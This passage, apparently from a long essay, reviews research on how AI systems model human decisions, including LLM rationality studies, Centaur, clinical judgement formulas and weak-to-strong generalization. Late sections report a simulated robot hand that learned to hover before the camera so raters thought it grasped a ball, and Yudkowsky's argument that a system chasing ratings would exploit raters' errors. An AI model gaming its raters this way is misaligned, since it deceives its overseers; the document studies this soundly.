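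Sutton and Silver both appear to stand by the essay. Sutton presented its ideas in a 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, at the annual conference of Amii, a Canadian AI institute. Silver made the same case in a lecture reported by Physics World, where he showed a film of a baby picking up and dropping toys to illustrate how a system might learn. *Era of Experience* (2026), a personal blog post, says that Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round. The post explains the company's purpose by referring to the essay. The talks and the company show commitment to the programme, but they are not evidence that the two-level reward works.

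### From closed games to open settings

The programme's best technical precedent outside games is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. Silver and Sutton report that it began with about a hundred thousand human proofs, then generated a hundred million more with the help of a program that checks each step. Absolute Zero, a language model trained by self-play, is another attempt to do without human examples. Formal mathematics shares the feature that made Go tractable, since a checker determines whether a proof is valid regardless of how anyone reacts. Success there is therefore weak evidence that the approach would work on tasks where people affect the outcome.

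*Overcooked* is only a game, but in some ways it is a better guide than Go. Like Go, it has fixed rules and an exact score. The main difference is that the human is a partner, and that was enough to make self-play agents perform badly, so the difficulty does not depend on vague goals or a messy world.

In open settings, the score may also leave out what a person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of *Overcooked* that includes tomatoes. A human player dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The AI partner has trained with a pool of agents that differ in their conventions but all aim for the highest score, which here means onion soup. It ignores the tomatoes, adds onions to the same pot and ruins the order. The paper's remedy is to add partners with many different preferences to the training pool, including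 preferences that lower the score. But designers have to think of those preferences, or find them in data, before training starts.

The results of an agent that manages someone's fitness depend on what that person does, and heart rate and step counts may leave out what the person cares about. Self-play offers no obvious substitute for data about that person.

Silver and Sutton's example of discovering a stronger material is closer to Go. A laboratory can measure an alloy's strength, and human opinions don't change the measurement, so a planner could do well with a model that contains no people. But if strength is the only reward, the model can also leave out the workers who will cut and grind the alloy, and a worker's warning that the dust is toxic would not change any of the planner's estimates.

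## What language models assume about human decisions

Base models train on text people wrote, so unlike AlphaGo Zero they learn from a large record of human decisions. They may still predict those decisions badly, because much of the text explains how people ought to decide, and post-training then rewards answers that human raters like. Several research groups have tested language models by asking them to predict choices people had already made.

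### Choices between gambles

Many of these tests use gambles because a simple rule, choosing the option with the highest expected value, supplies a standard of rational choice. A lottery's expected value is its average payout over many plays. Suppose one lottery pays $10 with a probability of 60% and $2 otherwise, and another pays $7 with a probability of 80% and $1 otherwise. The first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2, or $6.80, and the second 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1, or $5.80. Someone who follows the rule always picks the first. A noisily rational person who cares only about dollars picks it 73% of the time if β is 1 and 62% of the time if β is 2.

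Real choices follow patterns that this formula misses. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, quote a pair of questions by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a guaranteed $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Most people take the guaranteed $500. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a guaranteed loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000, and most people gamble. Yet both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or equal chances of $1,000 and $2,000. Every option is worth $1,500 on average, so if U(a) is the average amount of money, the formula gives each option a probability of 50% whatever the value of β. A system relying on it would not explain either majority, but a system that had learned how people respond to gains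 and losses could predict both.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 problems of this kind. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each, so the researchers knew how often people chose each option. They asked the models what one person would choose, what percentage of people would choose each option, and what the model would choose in a participant's place. They also compared immediate answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning.

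When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule (1 would be perfect agreement). Human choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. GPT-4o and the rule each give a plain A or B, so the reported mean squared error of 0.028 between them means that GPT-4o predicted people would follow the rule on about 97% of problems.

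The comparison between 0.94 and 0.48 somewhat exaggerates the gap. The human data are percentages, so differences in the size of the majority would lower the correlation even if most people followed the rule on every problem. Asking the model for percentages removes much of this problem, and GPT-4o's correlation with the rule was then 0.85, still far above the human 0.48.

GPT-4o's errors were different when it answered immediately, without reasoning. Its predictions then had a correlation of 0.28 with the rule and 0.48 with human choices. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to the immediate answers of a related model, GPT-4-Turbo. According to the best-fitting theory, the model usually predicted choices as if people weighed probabilities correctly, but in a minority of cases it ignored probabilities. Reasoning made GPT-4o's predictions too rational but also brought them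 closer to what people did, presumably because people pay some attention to expected value.

The wording of the question probably contributed. The prompt described someone choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages a calculation of expected value. The description of the chooser also mattered. In a side test, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions for men and women of various ages, and for a monkey. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions for the monkey correlated less with the expected-value rule than its predictions for people did (0.87, compared with 0.96 to 0.97), but more with actual human choices (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55). GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational behaviour, but did so more readily for a monkey. The monkey predictions no longer matched human choices better when the model answered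 immediately. Even with reasoning, the difference may be small, since predictions for an unspecified person reached a correlation of 0.61 with human choices in the main experiment.

In a test that varied the randomness of GPT-4o's answers, Liu and colleagues report a correlation with the rule after reasoning of 0.54 instead of 0.94, and they do not explain the difference. The 0.54 may be a copying error, because their table of correlations with human choices gives the same value for the same setting. The tests with different ages and sexes support 0.94.

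### Preferences inferred from choices

The second experiment by Liu and colleagues reverses the task. The model sees what a person chose and has to judge what that person likes. If someone takes a bag holding one black sweet and leaves a bag holding a red one and a blue one, that suggests a strong liking for black sweets. Taking the same bag suggests very little if it was the only one on offer.

The psychologists Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp had earlier asked people to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked a particular item. The human rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes noisily rational choice and uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's preferences. Liu and colleagues had language models compare all 1,081 pairs of these choices and built a ranking from the answers. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its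 ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking and 0.95 with the rational model's.

In a harder version, electric shocks replaced the sweets. Accepting one shock to avoid two is weak evidence of which shock a person minds least, since almost anyone would do so. People's rankings fitted the rational models a little less well, and GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87. It still correlated more strongly with people than with any of the rational models, where the highest correlation was 0.74. So GPT-4o may share some human shortcuts for interpreting behaviour.

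In this experiment the model treats a person's choice as evidence of their preferences. However, the 0.97 measures the model's agreement with human observers, and nobody checked whether those observers were right about a real chooser's preferences.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match people's expectations of one another better than they match people's behaviour. They suggest two possible causes, neither of which they tested. Editors remove mistakes and fallacies from much of the text that models train on, and raters in RLHF may reward what they expect a sensible person to say. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict choices in the gambles, although earlier psychological research had found that people expect others to be closer to indifferent about risk than they really are. It is therefore unknown whether GPT-4o overestimates human rationality more than a typical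 person does.

A model's predictions about people can also differ from the choices it makes itself. Bini and colleagues put classic psychological questions to twelve models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus agreed with the human majority on four of six questions, while the older Claude 2 agreed on one. The larger and newer models also gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, also found larger models more rational across a wide range of tests.

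### Base models and post-trained models

Post-training might cause some of the excess rationality. Researchers can test this by comparing a base model with the assistant its developer made from it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 such pairs from 23 model families, using 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games.

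In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends a product of varying quality to a buyer over 20 rounds and profits from every sale. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price proposals. The last group consists of two standard games, each played ten times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate with or betray the other. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. All the human participants played against language models or strategies derived from them. Some did not know this, and others knew only that it was possible.

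Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history of play up to a human decision, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to next words such as "accept" and "reject". They compared models in pairs and judged the better one to be the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did. They dropped comparisons if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the permitted answers or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3.

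Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons.

| Game | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |

The base models had a large lead in bargaining and negotiation, with median differences in correlation ranging from 0.22 to 0.43 depending on model size. In the repeated matrix games, the lead was only 0.04 to 0.11. The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁰, overstates the certainty because it was calculated as if the comparisons were independent. 97 of them came from the Qwen family, and related models are likely to succeed and fail together. But the base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

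The prompts probably don't explain why base models won more often than post-trained models. In the main comparison, base models saw plain text, while post-trained models saw the same content in the chat format they had been trained to expect. When both received plain text, base models still won five times as often. When both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on, base models won 5.3 times as often. Shapira and colleagues also varied the wording in bargaining and negotiation, for instance by telling the model to play a selfish or emotional person. When both kinds of model were asked outright to predict what a human would do, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons.

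The result reversed on games that people play only once. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on a collection of 2,416 such games, and 62 of 90 on lotteries like the one above. They also did better in the first round of bargaining, one of the longer games, where they won 61 comparisons to the base models' 32, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what people approve of from what they do. Raters tend to reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers. Over several rounds, real players bluff, hold grudges and punish opponents who treated them badly. They have less opportunity to do this when they make only one decision, so their choices stay closer to textbook strategy. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player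 can gain by deviating alone. The average correlation was 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models'.

RLHF could shift a model's predictions away from what people do and towards what raters approve of. The best solution to the standard RLHF objective has the same formula as anchored play in Diplomacy, with the base model in place of human habits, the reward in place of a move's value, and λ setting the penalty for departing from the base model. Suppose the base model gives a 40% probability to rejecting an offer out of resentment and 60% to accepting it, matching what people do. If raters' approval makes the reward for accepting 1 higher than the reward for rejecting, and λ is 0.5, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and the probability of rejection falls to 8%. The trained model might be a more agreeable negotiator, but it would greatly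 underestimate how often people refuse.

The reversal on one-shot games is evidence against the simpler explanation that post-training merely damages what the base model knew, because such damage should make predictions worse everywhere. But Shapira and colleagues also mention that textbook games appear often in training text and that post-training may reinforce the textbook answers. Their evidence for the role of approval is indirect, since they compared predictions with equilibria and not with raters' judgements of the same decisions. By contrast, Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes models' preferences more human-like, but they did not compare base models with post-trained ones, so their results cannot isolate RLHF's effect.

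Post-trained models can succeed at predicting people's choices between lotteries and still assume that people are too rational, as Liu and colleagues found. If people partly follow the expected-value rule, a prediction can improve by moving towards the rule and still end up too close to it. The studies also differed in that Shapira and colleagues didn't let models reason in writing before predicting, whereas in Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's predictions were most rational after reasoning. Shapira and colleagues' 120 pairs include none of the leading commercial assistants, because developers had to have published both the base and post-trained versions of each model.

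### Centaur, a model trained on experiments

Further training can also bring a model closer to what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on psychology experiments. They converted 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices, into text. Training adjusted only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and scored the model only on the words that recorded a participant's response. Like Maia in chess, Centaur was therefore trained to predict what people do.

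Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. On average (a geometric mean, calculated from their log-likelihoods), it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the unmodified Llama and about 57% for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also kept its lead over Llama when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, added a third option to a task with two, or tested it on logical reasoning, which they had excluded from training.

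A predictive model can help researchers tell noise in people's choices from errors in their model of those choices. In one experiment, participants chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, the new model fitted the data as well as Centaur did, so the choices that had looked random under the first rule did follow a pattern.

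Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) have questioned what Centaur learned. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, they distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person over a whole experiment. For example, in a task where one of two options pays out more often for 50 rounds and then the other does, a model that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right on most rounds, because people usually repeat their choices. But if the model plays the task by itself, it will never switch options.

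Centaur showed some of this weakness. When Namazova and colleagues let it play that task using its own earlier choices, it adapted to the change less well than the unmodified Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The behaviour it had to match came from a simple learning formula rather than from human participants. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players must notice that a hidden sorting rule has changed, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

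The two teams disagree about a task in which people choose between two options either once or six times. People explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't respond to the number of remaining choices or improve over the six choices as people do. Both sets of measurements may be correct, because a model can score about as well as people on average without timing its exploration as they do, but they support different conclusions about how closely Centaur's exploration resembles that of people.

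In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and removed information a person would need, either deleting the instructions or replacing them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised psychological models on all four tasks. It did so on two tasks even when it saw only the sequence of earlier choices. According to Liu and Ding, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* had already found that Centaur stayed well ahead without crucial parts of the instructions. A tendency to repeat or alternate answers could explain such results. Centaur did best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

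Others dispute that Centaur is a model of thought at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs cannot show that a system works the way they do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Binz and colleagues did not test the model severely, and that it behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

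Marcel Binz's main argument for Centaur is based on an experiment in which observers predicted the moves of human players and of an artificial player with similar statistics. Centaur predicted the humans' moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial player's 35% of the time, and human observers had shown the same difference. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must have picked up something important about human cognition. The result makes it less likely that Centaur relies only on crude statistics that any player would produce, but it does not address the finding by Namazova and colleagues that Centaur can predict people well and still behave unlike them.

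A model that takes the shortcut of predicting a person's next answer from their previous ten has found a regularity in their behaviour, but it has not represented their reason for answering. It could forecast a doctor's next entry from her habits without accounting for the fact that she had just examined the patient.

### When too much rationality looks like error

Overestimating people's rationality is nearly the opposite of treating their choices as noise. The excess rationality that Liu and colleagues measured corresponds to a β that is too low, whereas treating choices as noise means a very large β. But a system that assumes too much rationality can still dismiss ordinary behaviour as error if it is also wrong about what people want.

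In the example of the two lotteries, someone who needs $7 for the fare home should choose the second, because it pays at least $7 with a probability of 80%, compared with only 60% for the first. A system that assumes the person wants as many dollars as possible, as the prompts in Liu and colleagues' experiment stated, would have to count that choice as a mistake. Similarly, a player who rejects a profitable offer from an opponent who cheated earlier may care more about fairness than about the money, but a model that predicts acceptance may classify the refusal as a lapse. The experiments on gambles and games do not show whether models do this, because they ended with the prediction and did not test how a model responds to a person who contradicts it.

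If the system is unsure about the goal, assuming too much rationality can instead lead it to mistake a slip for evidence of a different goal. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the person needing the fare, in which case they will certainly choose the second lottery, and 90% to them just wanting more dollars. With β at 0.25, a person who wants dollars would choose the second lottery less than 2% of the time, so when the person chooses it, the system raises its probability that they need the fare to 86%. With β at 2, the probability rises to only 23%, because that value implies that slips are common. If the person had misread the first lottery, the system with the lower β would assign a high probability to a need that did not exist.

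## Models that outperform the people whose judgements they learned from

A system can learn from people's judgements, predict them imperfectly and still be more accurate than the people who made them. This happens when the parts of their judgements it fails to predict are mostly mistakes. Psychologists demonstrated this in the 1960s using only weighted sums of test scores.

### Formulas fitted to experts

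In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas that imitated them. The psychologists had all read the same 861 personality-test profiles, each consisting of 11 scores, of psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. They rated on an 11-step scale how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and the formulas' predictions with those diagnoses.

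The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average formula's predictions correlated 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the person they imitated. The advantage persisted when Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the remaining patients, where they were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. Psychologists call this method of imitating a person's judgements with a formula *judgemental bootstrapping*.

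Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. Boredom, fatigue and distraction can lead a psychologist to rate the same profile differently on two occasions, whereas a formula always gives it the same score. An equation from earlier research on clinical judgement makes this more precise:

r(person) = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

r(formula) = G·R_e

R_s measures how well a weighted sum of the scores predicts the person's ratings, and R_e measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the part of the ratings that the first sum doesn't explain and the part of the diagnoses that the second doesn't explain, so it is above zero if the person notices something real that no weighted sum can express.

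On average, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the person, the first term is 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second adds 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05, for a total of about 0.29. So dropping the unexplained part of the ratings improved accuracy overall, even though that part included some valid judgement, perhaps about particular combinations of scores.

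Averaging was a better way to remove inconsistency. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging tends to cancel out individual lapses while keeping any insight the psychologists share. The drawback is that every psychologist has to rate every patient.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a similar result from a study Dawes published in 1971. A psychology department's admissions committee rated applicants, and the teaching staff later rated the students' performance. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the staff's ratings, compared with 0.25 for a formula fitted to the committee's ratings. This is weak evidence by itself, because the figure for the committee comes from only 23 students.

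Dawes knew of one published study in which the models did not outperform the people they were fitted to. Loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were correct for 74% of the firms on average, while formulas fitted to the officers' judgements were correct for 72%. But some of the financial ratios in the study had very uneven distributions. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the formulas, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officer they were fitted to.

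### What the experts contributed

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, showed that formulas with random weights also beat real judges. This challenged the idea that a formula modelled on an expert does better by keeping the expert's sound policy and discarding only the lapses in applying it. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, fixed only the direction of each weight in advance, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each of five data sets. The table gives the average correlations with the true outcomes, as Dawes later reported them.

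| What people predicted | People | Formulas fitted to them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

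Random weights did at least as well as the people in all five cases, and in most cases they did about as well as the fitted formulas or better. Equal weights did better still. The weights that Goldberg extracted from his psychologists therefore had little value as a record of expertise, since almost any consistent weighting in the right direction would have worked.

People still had to decide which facts the formulas would use and whether each one was a good or a bad sign. In a study Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They recorded a number of features and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did. A system trained on those records to predict survival could have ignored the doctors' ratings, but it would still have needed the features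 they recorded.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He also gave the standard example of what a formula misses. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears this should abandon the formula's prediction, but the formula has no input for broken legs. Such facts are too rare and varied for anyone to list them all in advance, and records of past cinema visits would contain too few examples for a regression to learn from.

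A formula fitted to an expert's judgements discards the expert's lapses, but it also discards correct judgements based on facts it has no input for. Suppose a doctor and a formula disagree on 120 of 1,000 patients. The doctor has slipped on 100 of them, and on the other 20 she has noticed a decisive fact that the formula lacks. If the formula's inputs can't distinguish the 20 from the 100, always following the formula is better than always following the doctor, because it overrides her 20 times when she is right but avoids 100 errors. A system that could ask the doctor for her reasons might avoid most of both kinds of error.

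How much this matters depends on how common broken legs are and how well people recognise them. In some of the early studies that Meehl reviewed, clinicians had information that the equation lacked but still did no better. Dawes found no study in which clinical judgement beat statistical prediction when both used the same recorded facts, though that condition excludes broken legs by design. He also reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no known clinician had matched its overall accuracy. The staff may well have been right about those errors, but if they dropped the formula entirely instead of overruling it only in those cases, they probably made more errors in total.

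### Strong students with weak teachers

Judgemental bootstrapping reliably removes only one human failing, inconsistency. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information means, a formula fitted to their judgements will reproduce it. The same problem arises in training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well, such as checking a million lines of complicated code.

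Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers to half of a set of questions, then had it answer the other half. They used its answers, including the mistakes, as training labels for a much larger model. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers. The models were all base models from the same family as GPT-4, and the largest was GPT-4 itself.

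They summarised each result as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

All three terms are scores on the same test. The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In a side experiment with photographs, the weak teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a PGR of about 0.42.

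In the main experiments, students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts depending on the task:

- On 22 sets of language questions, covering topics such as ethics, common sense and the tone of a sentence, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest teachers. The largest students often recovered more than half.
- On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers and over 40% when the teacher was only a little smaller. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less.
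- On predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

The poor result on chatbot answers matters most for RLHF, because judging those answers is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simple form would probably work badly for superhuman models. They raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without the human preferences. For chess, a chain of intermediate models, each teaching the next, worked better than having the weakest model teach the strongest directly.

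### Training a student to disagree

The largest improvement on the language questions came from a change to the training objective that Burns and colleagues call an auxiliary confidence loss:

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, f_w) + α·CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability for "yes", f_w is the teacher's, and f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to yes or no. CE, the cross-entropy, is a standard penalty for giving a low probability to the target. The weight α starts at 0, rises over the first fifth of training, and reaches 0.75 for the largest students.

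The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a blend of the teacher's answer and its own. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the student's rounded answer is "no", and α is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or 20%, so training moves the student towards "no" even though the teacher's answer was "yes". With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. When the student was only slightly stronger than its teacher, it made results slightly worse.

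Here, developers deliberately trained a model to give its supervisor's judgement less weight. This worked because the large models had already learned more about these questions than their teachers had. But α does not depend on which of them is right about a particular question. If the teacher's answer were correct because of a "broken leg", an unusual fact that the student had missed, the extra term would still train the student to dismiss that answer as it would a mistake.

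Without the extra term, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of their teachers' errors. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the teacher's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because a larger network has more capacity to learn them.

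Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why human supervision may work less well than their results suggest. First, their student models had no special knowledge of how small language models go wrong, but a model trained on human text may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Second, the student's original training text probably contained many similar questions with good answers, so the labels only had to bring out knowledge that people had already written down. The experiment with photographs partly addresses the second concern, because the student there had seen no labels before AlexNet's.

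They tested an extreme version of the first concern by adding the teacher's answer to every question. Predicting the teacher then required no skill, and the student did little else. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05, with a wide margin of error.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose someone labels thousands of X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" and gets 30% of them wrong at random. A program then learns to predict the labels. Each label has a 70% chance of being correct, so the best guess at any label is the correct diagnosis. The program will match only 70% of the labels however long it trains, but with enough examples it can diagnose every patient correctly.

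A second labeller also gets 30% wrong, but these are always the X-rays in which the shadow lies behind the heart. A program that gives correct diagnoses would again match 70% of the labels, but this time a program that reproduces the mistake would match all of them. Training a program to predict the labels accurately therefore favours the one that gets 30% of its diagnoses wrong.

Both labellers are right 70% of the time, so their accuracy can't be used to predict which program will outperform its labeller. Adding labellers helps only when their errors are independent. If five people each err at random on 30% of cases, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. But if all five overlook shadows behind the heart, the vote is still wrong on the same 30% of cases.

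Burns and colleagues found the same contrast in an experiment on science questions. They built weak teachers that used only some of the internal features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly. The students hardly improved on these teachers. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the correct answers until the labels were exactly as inaccurate as the weak teachers' labels. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. In another test, the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, and students learned that pattern faster than the ordinary mistakes of a weak model.

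Yudkowsky relies on the same distinction in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to end in catastrophe. He argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learned perfectly what earns a high rating would also learn those errors. If it then pursued high ratings with great skill, it would seek out situations where people judge wrongly.

Neural networks can learn to give correct answers even when most of their training labels are wrong, provided the errors are spread out. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from data in which wrong labels vastly outnumbered right ones, and the networks still did well. If an image of a 7 has one correct label and 20 drawn at random from the ten digits, then on average "7" appears three times and every other digit twice,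 so the correct label is still the most common. But if most of the wrong labels on images of 7 had been "1", that would have been the most common label, and a network trained to predict labels would have learned to identify 7s as 1s.

The experiments on random errors don't answer Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns errors of a different type. A better reply is that his conclusion applies to a perfect learner, and real training stops well short of that. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments trained on limited data and copied only some of their teachers' mistakes, and larger students copied fewer. This is less reassuring if a model can easily predict its human raters' errors. Maia's success at predicting blunders suggests that club chess players' errors are fairly easy to predict. GPT-4o was poor at predicting people's departures from the expected-value rule in choices between gambles,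 so it might be slower to learn them.

Rare errors in the labels can matter a lot once a system searches for high ratings. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to grasp the ball. The raters may have judged most clips correctly, but the hand had learned a position that they consistently misjudged. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately their students predicted preferences, not what happens when another model is trained to score highly with such a student as its reward model.

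### Later theory and experiments

Researchers have since worked out in simplified settings when a student can outperform its teacher. For example, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a student can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

Disagreement with the teacher can be a sign that the student is more accurate. Suppose the teacher's errors have two unrelated parts, with squared sizes of 9 and 16, and the student can reproduce only the first. When the student fits the teacher's labels as closely as it can, its squared error is 9, compared with the teacher's 25. The squared disagreement between them is 16, which equals the reduction in squared error. This argument assumes that the student can represent the truth and that the only things it cannot represent are errors. If it cannot represent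 a rare but decisive fact, such as a broken leg, disagreement makes it less accurate. The 2025 paper's bounds for classification also show that a student depends on an accurate and well-calibrated teacher, and that too much training makes it copy the teacher's mistakes.

Some later results are very positive. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks in which a wider student learns from a narrower teacher. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to a hundredth. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or absent.

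*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that existing explanations all give the student some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger constraints on its parameters, or training that stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper studies a student with none of these advantages, which has the same capacity as its teacher and follows the same training rule to the end. It also studies students with greater capacity, where the student's size and the number of examples the teacher labels both affect the outcome.

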